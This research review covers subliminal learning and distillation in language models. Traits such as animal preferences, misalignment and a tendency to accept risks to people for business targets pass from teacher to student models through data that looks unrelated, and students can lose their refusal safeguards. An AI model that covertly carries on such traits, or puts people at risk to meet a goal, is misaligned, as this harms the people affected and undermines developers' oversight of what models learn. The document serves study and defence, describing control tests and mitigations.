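Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. In their main experiment, they use a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the teacher that it loves owls. They then give the teacher a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the sequence. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, without the system prompt. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it names owls much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

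The control is a student trained in the same way on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction. It shows whether training on number sequences would change the student's favourite animal anyway. Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the data itself. They asked other models to judge the numbers, and they put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). Neither method revealed the preference for owls.

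Later experiments with open models show how large the effect can be, and how much it depends on the training settings. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats. A student with all its weights trained named the cat 3% of the time. The figure was 87% for a student trained with LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the weights and learns a small addition to each weight matrix. (The rank of that addition limits how complicated it can be, and here it was 1, the minimum.)

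Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA because it disappeared with full training and was weak at both very low and very high ranks. Feng and colleagues corrected this result by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, after which transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Full training could also pass on the preference but needed far more data. Penalising large changes to the weights made transfer stronger, although one might expect it to protect the student.

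Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred through eight new fine-tuning tasks, each with a control teacher that had a neutral system prompt. Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher learned to count letters and then wrote answers to other prompts. A student trained on those answers reached 59.8% on letter counting in the best set-up, while a control student stayed at about 27%, the level of the original model.

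Cloud and colleagues also tested a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers, and its student became misaligned too. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* therefore described the risk as ranging from a love of owls to "something more dangerous".

Traits don't always transfer. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that some traits transferred better than others and that one of its three models showed almost no effect. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer failed when teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* found the same with Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.5% on letter counting after training on the Qwen teacher's text and 9.3% after training on the control text. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training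 raised its score to 80.9%.

### The theorem on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that seemed to explain this failure. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. If the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it can't move away from the teacher, and it moves closer to the trait unless its step is exactly at right angles to the teacher's.

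The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Let d be the direction of the teacher's step and ε its size, and let J describe how the outputs on some unrelated input change as the weights change. The two models' outputs then differ by about εJd. The student's step, with learning rate η, is ηεJᵀJd. To see whether it points the same way as the teacher's, take the inner product of the two directions:

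$$d \cdot \left(\eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J\, d\right) = \eta\,\varepsilon\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The component of the student's step along the teacher's step is proportional to a squared length, so it can't be negative. The teacher's step lowered a loss that measured the trait, so if that component is positive, a small student step lowers the same loss.

In a small example, the teacher and student each have two weights, all starting at 0, and output the sum of each weight times its input. The input (1, 1) represents the question about owls, and training moves both of the teacher's weights to 0.1. On the unrelated input (2, −1), the teacher then outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. One training step towards the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the student's weights to 0.02 and −0.01. The student's output on the owl question rises from 0 to 0.01, even though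 its second weight moves away from the teacher's.

If the student instead starts with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, its output on the owl question is again 0, but its output on the unrelated input is 1.5, far above the teacher's 0.1. The same training step lowers its output on the owl question to −0.14. Most of the gap between the two models now comes from their different starting weights, so closing it doesn't reliably move the student towards the trait.

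Real distillation breaks most of the assumptions. It takes thousands of steps, and with hard labels the student trains on sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. Shared starting weights also may not be enough for a trait to pass to the student. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) tested a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs, yet it recognized digits with 54.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. When the researchers raised the teacher's learning rate, so that its weights moved further from the shared start, the student's accuracy fell to 10.4%, though the teacher still recognized 94.8% of digits.

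The theorem also gives a condition under which transfer happens, but it doesn't prove that transfer is impossible otherwise. The belief that both models *must* share starting weights came from the experiments in which traits failed to transfer between model families.

### Transfer between models with different starting weights

That belief weakened during 2026. In a variant called phantom transfer, Andrew Draganov and colleagues used a teacher with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, to answer ordinary instructions. They removed every answer that mentioned the preferred subject, but the preference still transferred between model families. However, as Feng and colleagues note, follow-up work found traces of the preference in the text that people and language models could often spot, so the data wasn't really unrelated to the preference.

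In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found a clearer exception in a digit-reading network like Chauhan and Shah's. A student given new random weights in its hidden layers still learned to read digits from noise if there were enough extra outputs. A student with a different architecture could learn this way too. Learning failed completely when they randomised the student's digit outputs. In this network, teacher and student needed compatible output layers but not the same weights elsewhere.

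In October 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested the question in language models. It mainly used versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million parameters, that differ in starting weights, the order of pretraining data, or both. The released models that supposedly had different starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers pretrained their own. They fine-tuned each teacher to favour an animal, collected 10,000 filtered number sequences from it and trained students on them. They then measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". Each control student trained on numbers from the teacher's model before fine-tuning.

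| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) | 95th percentile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
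| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Pythia with 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

"Above every control" is a strict standard. To test the dog preference in two Pythia models that share only their pretraining text, the researchers tried 56 training settings, each with one control student and ten students of different teachers. A run counts only if it scores higher than all 56 controls. If the teachers' numbers had no effect, about 10 of the 560 runs, or just under 2%, would do so by chance.

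To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels "control" and "treated" 20,000 times within each setting and recounted. For all pairs that differed in both starting weights and data order, 95% of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer such runs. The real count was 5,010 out of 26,879.

So transfer does happen without shared starting weights, but the effect is usually tiny. The 0.8-point median excludes the 81% of runs that didn't beat every control, most of which probably gained less. The size also depended on the animal, with medians of 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs. Some students gained far more, including one that gained 61 points. Even a small rise can be large relative to the starting point, because these models originally gave the chosen animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%.

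These results are more consistent with the earlier failures than they first appear, because an experiment with one pair of models and one training setting could easily miss an effect of this size. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Shared starting weights aren't necessary for transfer, but traits pass through text much more strongly when the whole model is shared.

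### Transfer through the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation was much less sensitive to the choice of model. The student continued ordinary text, the researchers removed passages that mentioned animals, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including Pythia with OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The researchers counted a pair only if the average gain was at least 2 points and its 95% interval lay above zero. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more from a different model than from a teacher built on the student's own model.

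The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities included words related to them, so "unrelated" describes this data only loosely. Words related to the target animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model. When the researchers trained on the top ten tokens and removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply but didn't disappear. Between Pythia-160M and the 410-million-parameter version, almost no transfer remained. The main lesson for developers is that filtering the text doesn't remove related words from the teacher's probabilities.

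Using less text wouldn't help much either. A few hundred distinct passages, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

### Sending and receiving a trait

How well a model passes on a trait is a poor guide to how well it picks one up. Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little of it from any of them. Four of the 30 teacher-student pairs failed, and all four had a large Pythia model as the teacher and Pythia-160M as the student.

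The same split appears within one model's pretraining. Under on-policy distillation, teachers made from a checkpoint at 2,000 steps could influence students made from later checkpoints. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. With number sequences, multiplying a teacher factor by a student factor, and correcting for how close the two checkpoints were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer between Pythia checkpoints. A teacher that fails to influence one student may therefore still influence another.

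Measuring the teacher's own preference is not enough either. In one comparison, the researchers changed only where the statements about bears appeared in the teacher's fine-tuning documents. Teachers trained with the statements at the start of each document were about as biased as those trained with them at the end, but passed on far less of the bias.

Most of the detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards and wasn't trained as an assistant. The traits were mainly preferences for animals, with some tests of trees and colours. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. The teachers could be damaged too, because the selection rule admitted those whose loss on ordinary text had risen by up to 3, enough to cut the typical probability they gave the correct next token twentyfold.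 The control students lost similar language ability without gaining the preference, so damage alone doesn't explain the results. In OLMo, transfer occurred with hardly any damage to the students.

### How the data carries the trait

An early explanation was that a model's output layer ties certain numbers to certain animals, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of, say, "087". Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that the trait still transferred when they trained only on numbers without such ties. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. If the owl teacher would continue with a 4 and the cat teacher with a 7, that digit is a divergence token. Only about 5% of tokens are divergence tokens, but leaving them out of the loss removes the effect. This finding doesn't explain why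 learning a few digits makes a student favour owls.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector from the teacher's outputs. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can push a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its hidden states (its activations). The researchers computed one by taking the average difference between a model's activations under the trait prompt and under a neutral prompt. When they added this vector to a model without the trait prompt, the model's number sequences passed on the trait. Removing the vector from a prompted teacher stopped nearly all of the transfer. The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of its new behaviour.

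This would explain why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that an animal's steering vector predicted well how strongly the preference for that animal transferred (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the model's answers and the preference didn't transfer. It would also explain why transfer between model families is weak. A vector that means "cat" also has accidental effects on which numbers a model writes, and those effects differ between models. When the researchers steered OLMo with its own vector for a trait, it got worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same trait.

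Hadley and Gultepe have evidence against this account. In Gemma and Llama, students of steered teachers copied the steering vector closely, but students of prompted teachers didn't, even though they acquired the preference at least as well. The findings may differ partly because the vectors did. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the change caused by the teacher's actual prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to learn a steering vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers. In Pythia, the link between steering and transfer disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly the teacher held the preference.

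Hadley and Gultepe think the signal comes from accidental connections in the weights. They added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights before the experiment, and transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, carried the trait, the noise should have weakened transfer.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the observation that instructions change a model's log-probabilities in a roughly linear way. Training on examples that an instruction makes more likely should then push a student in roughly the same direction as the instruction itself. They test this without having the teacher write anything. From an existing dataset of prompts, each with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, they select the pairs with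 the highest values of

$$w = \log \frac{P_s(a)}{P_s(b)} - \log \frac{P_0(a)}{P_0(b)}$$

where Pₛ is the probability the teacher gives an answer when it also sees the instruction, such as one to love owls, and P₀ is the probability without it. If the instruction raises the preferred answer's lead in log-probability from 0.5 to 2.0, the pair scores 1.5. A student trained to favour the preferred answers in the selected pairs picks up the trait, although it never sees the instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that these effects reach different student models, unlike those of the original number experiments. Full answers in ordinary language give different models much more in common to respond to than digits do.

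*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested whether traits transfer simply because a biased teacher uses some numbers more often. The researchers counted how often the teacher began its answer with each number, then built sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours. Training on these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger assistant models, shuffling a teacher's numbers had removed most of the effect.

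| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence tokens | Leaving out about 5% of tokens removes the effect | Why those tokens produce this particular trait |
| Steering vectors | Some traits don't transfer, and few cross between families | Prompted students that don't copy the vector; transfer between Pythia and OLMo |
| Log-linearity | Selected text can change students from several families | Why number sequences work so much better within one model |
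| Number frequencies | Transfer in Pythia survives without any order in the numbers | The weak result in OLMo and in shuffled data from larger models |

These explanations are compatible. Divergence tokens and number frequencies describe the signal in the data, while steering vectors describe what changes inside the student. How much each explanation accounts for may also differ between models.

### A test with a control student

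A developer can test a distilled student by training a control, which is a second copy of the original model. The control gets the same prompts, number of examples and settings, but its training answers come from a teacher that lacks the suspected trait. Suppose the student mentions a brand in 5% of its answers before training and 14% afterwards, while the control reaches 11%. Only 3 of the student's 9 extra percentage points can come from the difference between the teachers.

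The best control teacher is the same model before the training that may have added the trait. For on-policy distillation, the Pythia researchers used a placebo teacher, which was the same model fine-tuned on similar documents that never mentioned animals.

One control run isn't enough. With 19 matched controls, a distilled student would score highest by luck alone one time in 20. Repeats should also use newly generated data, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used in training.

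The developer should test for the trait before and after training, with both direct and indirect questions. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers, such as short stories. The developer can also ask a few unrelated questions, such as simple sums, to check whether the student has merely started producing the animal's name regardless of the question.

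The questions should also cover neighbouring traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 possible answers after each training run, and in 75.3% of cases some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, training on the outputs of a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's exact trait still came first far more often than the 1 in 30 expected by chance.

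A test can also miss a trait if it uses the wrong system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student fine-tuned under a system prompt naming ChatGPT chose the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, 13.0% under an empty one and 0.9% under Qwen's default. So the developer should test with both the training prompt and the one users will get. In OLMo, transfer within the same model peaked early and fell to about half its peak by the end of training, so it is also worth testing saved checkpoints, especially if one might be released.

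Repeating the distillation with a teacher from another family, using the same prompts, also helps identify the source of a trait. If the trait appears only with the original teacher, that teacher is the likely source. If it appears with both, the cause may be the prompts, or both teachers may have the trait. Switching families should also reduce transfer through hidden signals when the student trains on the teacher's text, but the bear experiments give no reason to expect this with on-policy distillation.

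All of these questions depend on the developer suspecting a particular trait, but some newer methods search for traits without a list. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, introduce a "weight lens" that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* recovers a system prompt that reflects the trait hidden in a dataset. The researchers had planted the traits in these tests, so finding no trait with these methods doesn't prove that a student has inherited none.

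### Several independent teachers

Chauhan and Shah's digit-reading network suggests a way to weaken the effect. They averaged the three extra outputs of several teachers, each with its own random starting weights, and trained the student to match the average:

| Teachers | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| 1, sharing the student's starting weights | 64.3% |
| 2 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 19.8% |

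(The 64.3% is higher than the 54.3% in their main experiment because the random seeds differed.) The averaged outputs still contained about as much information about the digits as one teacher's did, but the student couldn't use it, apparently because each teacher encoded the digits differently. Averaging also makes the outputs less variable, but correcting for that lowered accuracy with five teachers further, to about 14%.

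Chauhan and Shah say they haven't tested this remedy in a realistic distillation pipeline or checked that the student would still learn what the developer wants. Averaging outputs also differs from the more common practice of mixing text written by several teachers. Averaging can only cancel signals that the teachers encode differently. If three teachers all give "bear" an unusually high probability, their average will too.

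## Checking the student's safety behaviour after distillation

Distillation can change how safely a student behaves, even when its training data is harmless. The student may lose safeguards it had before distillation, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb. It may fail to gain the safeguards its teacher has. It may also pick up the teacher's tendencies, such as a willingness to put people at risk to meet a business target. A test that detects one of these problems can miss the others.

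Researchers usually measure safeguards by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model helps with. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are two standard collections of such requests.

### Safeguards the student loses

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into small ones from the same families, using a public set of 15,000 harmless instructions. The loss gave equal weight to the set's own reference answers and to the teacher's probabilities. The table shows the attack success rate on the test where each student got worst:

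| Student | Test | Before training | Reference answers only | Distilled | Distilled without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

The "reference answers only" students were trained without a teacher. For Gemma and Qwen, these students lost as much of their safety behaviour as the distilled students did, so ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain the loss. Training on the teacher's probabilities increased the loss only for Llama.

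Chat markers are special tokens that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Leaving them out of training reduced the damage, even though the researchers tested every model with them. It also reduced the benefit, since Llama's score for following instructions rose from 19.8 to 24.8 instead of 29.0. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. In their results for Llama and Gemma, however, having the markers in both teacher and student seems to matter most, because no attack success rate rose by more than 2.3 points when only one of them had the markers.

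*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. The share of harmful medical prompts that Llama answered unsafely rose from 46% to 86%. But the test had only 50 prompts, and the teacher answered 66% of them unsafely, so the teacher had few safeguards to pass on.

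Distillation can worsen some safety measures and improve others. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation from DeepSeek. Most became less likely to refuse risky questions in Chinese. Harmful answers became rarer in some models but more common in two Qwen2.5 models.

### Safeguards that do not transfer

Training a student on a safe teacher's answers to harmful requests can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on answers by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. After training, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from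 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that this could be chance.

The researchers suspect that the damage came from o1-mini's borderline answers, in which it discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A judge model classed a third of the answers as borderline, and removing them reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students also lost 5 to 8 points on school maths problems. This loss persisted without the borderline answers, so the training probably damaged more than the students' safeguards.

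Reasoning text can contain harmful details even when the final answer is safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found five risky patterns in reasoning that a teacher model had written for safety training. In one pattern, the reasoning described a request as harmful but then elaborated on it anyway. Removing every risky sample would have left only 6.6% of the data.

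### Dispositions acquired from the teacher

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) tested whether the choice of teacher affects a student's later decisions when every teacher gives correct, harmless answers. It uses "imprinting" to mean a lasting shift in behaviour that depends on which teacher the student learned from.

Training Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios produced two versions of the model. In one scenario, a proposed change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to go ahead with it.

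Both versions then took ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and must choose between meeting its goal and keeping people safe. For example, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by using routes with a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-accepting version chose the safer option in 24.9% of these scenarios, compared with 50.6% for the original model and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding version. The two versions' scores on knowledge tests and their refusals of harmful requests didn't change significantly.

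The teachers then answered science, maths and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that all the teachers could answer correctly, and trained students on one correct answer to each. The students' harm avoidance was as follows (the gaps come from unrounded figures):

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
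|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students learned a large part of the 31.4-point difference between their teachers from worked answers to ordinary questions. Ministral comes from Mistral and Granite from IBM, while Qwen2.5 comes from the same developer as the teacher but belongs to an earlier model family.

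Two more runs with new random seeds gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The table shows the largest of the three gaps for each model. The averages are 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 19.6 for Granite, so the effect is still large, and it was in the same direction in every run.

Part of the change was a general increase in caution. In scenarios where only property was at risk, Qwen2.5 chose the practical option 93.5% of the time before training and 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. The teachers were also deliberately made to differ, so two ordinary teachers might produce a smaller gap.

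The effect was much weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The teachers' harm avoidance differed by 26.8 points (21.2% and 48.0%), but their students' differed by only 13.5 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen didn't find the cause. Mistral developed both Ministral and the model the teachers were made from, so a shared developer evidently isn't enough for strong transfer.

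The teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. With the Qwen3 teachers, the direction of change depended on the student. Qwen2.5 complied with 34.1% of SORRY-Bench requests before training and 40.7% to 48.9% afterwards, whichever teacher it had. Ministral and Granite complied with fewer requests after training. A developer who tests only refusals could therefore miss a disposition the student acquired from its teacher.

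### Where the disposition is in the data

Some of the signal is in the divergence tokens, where the two teachers would write different next tokens. These made up about 2% of the text. Many were everyday words, such as "how" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" for the harm-avoiding one, and the most frequent had no obvious connection to safety.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
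|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random tokens, same number | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out the divergence tokens cut the gap by 29% for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite, without significantly changing accuracy on new questions. The Granite result is more convincing because Qwen2.5's reduced gap of 19.6 points is within the range of its ordinary runs with different seeds.

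The disposition also transferred through on-policy distillation, which used no teacher-written text. The gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite over three runs. Tang and Yen used a learning rate ten times lower for on-policy distillation and didn't tune it, so these smaller gaps don't show that the method is safer.

### Rewriting and later safety training

If the teacher's choice of words carries the disposition, having another model rewrite the answers might remove it. Tang and Yen had each untrained student model paraphrase the teachers' answers. In every combination of rewriter and student, students trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's paraphrased answers remained more harm-avoidant than those trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. The gap varied widely. When Granite rewrote the answers, it was 26.5 points for Qwen2.5 students but only 7.3 for Granite students.

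Rewriting can also add the rewriting model's own influence. Ministral, which had the lowest harm avoidance of the three, rewrote the harm-avoiding teacher's answers for Qwen2.5. After training on the rewritten answers, Qwen2.5 was 10.1 points less harm-avoidant than before. A developer should therefore treat a rewriting model as another teacher and test its dispositions too.

Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students afterwards with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They used 5,000 general safety pairs:

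| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

DPO made all four students safer but didn't remove the gap between students of different teachers, which fell from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. It also reduced HarmBench attack success to 7% or less. But the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student then chose the practical option less often in property-only scenarios, down from 92.7% to 75.4% of the time.

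Fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers to the same prompts made the students less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and HarmBench attack success rose to at least 60%. Training on data labelled "safety data" therefore doesn't remove the need to test the student afterwards.

### Do illicitly distilled models keep safeguards?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* states that models built this way are unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards, but gives no test results to support this.

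The statement is partly true by construction, because some safeguards are separate classifiers that block requests before the model answers, and a student can't learn those from the model's text. A company collecting answers about coding will also see few refusals. The experiments with o1-mini show that even thousands of safe answers may not pass on a teacher's safeguards.

But a company can add its own safety training after distillation, so the finished model may still refuse harmful requests. *RefusalBench*, a 2026 comparison of models on biology research prompts, includes models from all three companies:

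| Model | Refused, all graded prompts | Refused, harmless prompts | Refused, clearly dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 95% | 91% | about 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9% | 6% | about 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 0% | about 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 77% | about 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | about 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | about 1% |

(The last column adds each model's published discrimination score to its refusal rate on harmless prompts. The clearly dangerous prompts are a separate set.)

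Kimi scored high because it refused nearly everything, which shows little judgement. DeepSeek refused almost nothing, but so did the Mistral and Llama models, whose developers Anthropic didn't accuse of illicit distillation. We therefore can't treat low refusal rates as evidence of such distillation, and these figures don't show what caused the low rates.

In 2025 CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on security. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results don't show how the models' refusals compare.

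A US official has alleged that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why the model did worse on cyberattack tests than on general ones, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced cyberattack requests. If this hypothesis is right, the teacher's safeguards limited which dangerous skills the student could learn, even though the student didn't inherit those safeguards.

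Anthropic's statement is therefore reasonable as a prediction about distillation alone. It is too strong as a prediction about every finished model.

### Distillation that improves safety

Some safeguards do transfer, and the teacher needn't be more capable than the student. The teacher in Shang, Zhang and colleagues' *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model whose developers had included safety material in its pretraining. The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the corresponding model with ordinary pretraining. All the models also trained on the same ordinary safety data.

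Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems, which often weakens safeguards by accident, and measured average attack success on four tests:

| Model | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary safety data only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student, on-policy, teacher with ordinary pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Student, trained on SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
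| Student, on-policy with SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% |

On-policy distillation from SafeLM gave the student much of the teacher's resistance without its weaker general ability. The student averaged 48.2% on four tests of general ability, compared with SafeLM's 27.4%.

The researchers attribute the result to having the student write the text, because the teacher can then correct the student's own unsafe continuations. But their on-policy method used reverse KL, while their version with the teacher's text used forward KL, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of the KL direction.

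The effect also held across model families, though less strongly. After maths training, attack success was 11.6% instead of 18.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and 11.9% instead of 16.7% for an 8-billion one. With a cruder way of matching the two tokenizers, attack success for the smaller Llama was 23.6%, worse than with ordinary safety training. But once at least 20% of the later training data was harmful, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than one without the special teacher.

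A much larger teacher can make a student safer by explaining its refusals. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student on 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 explained what was harmful about a request before refusing it. The average attack success rate fell from 66.7% to 6.7%, while the average score on maths and knowledge tests stayed at about 65%. An older set of 1,000 teacher-written safety examples had raised the attack success rate to 70.5%, so the content of the examples mattered more than having a teacher write them.

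Distillation can also make removed knowledge harder to recover. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, but further training can bring the knowledge back. Shang and colleagues instead distilled a 7-billion-parameter student from a model whose developers had kept hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of that knowledge, where lower is better, changed as follows:

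| Method | Before maths training | After maths training | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Distillation from the model without the knowledge | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

The distilled student started with slightly more of the hazardous knowledge but recovered almost none during maths training, though with some loss of general ability. This test measures accidental recovery. Someone who wanted the knowledge back would train on biology instead. Shang and colleagues also cite Lee and others (2026), who used distillation to make unlearned knowledge harder to relearn.

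Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that distillation can also make two models vulnerable to the same attacks.

### What to test, and against which baseline

A developer needs at least two baselines, which are the student before training and the same student taught by a different teacher. Two results from Tang and Yen show why:

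| Student and measure | Before training | Teacher of interest | Different teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, harm avoidance (higher is safer) | 24.1% | 28.1% (harm-accepting) | 44.7% (original) |
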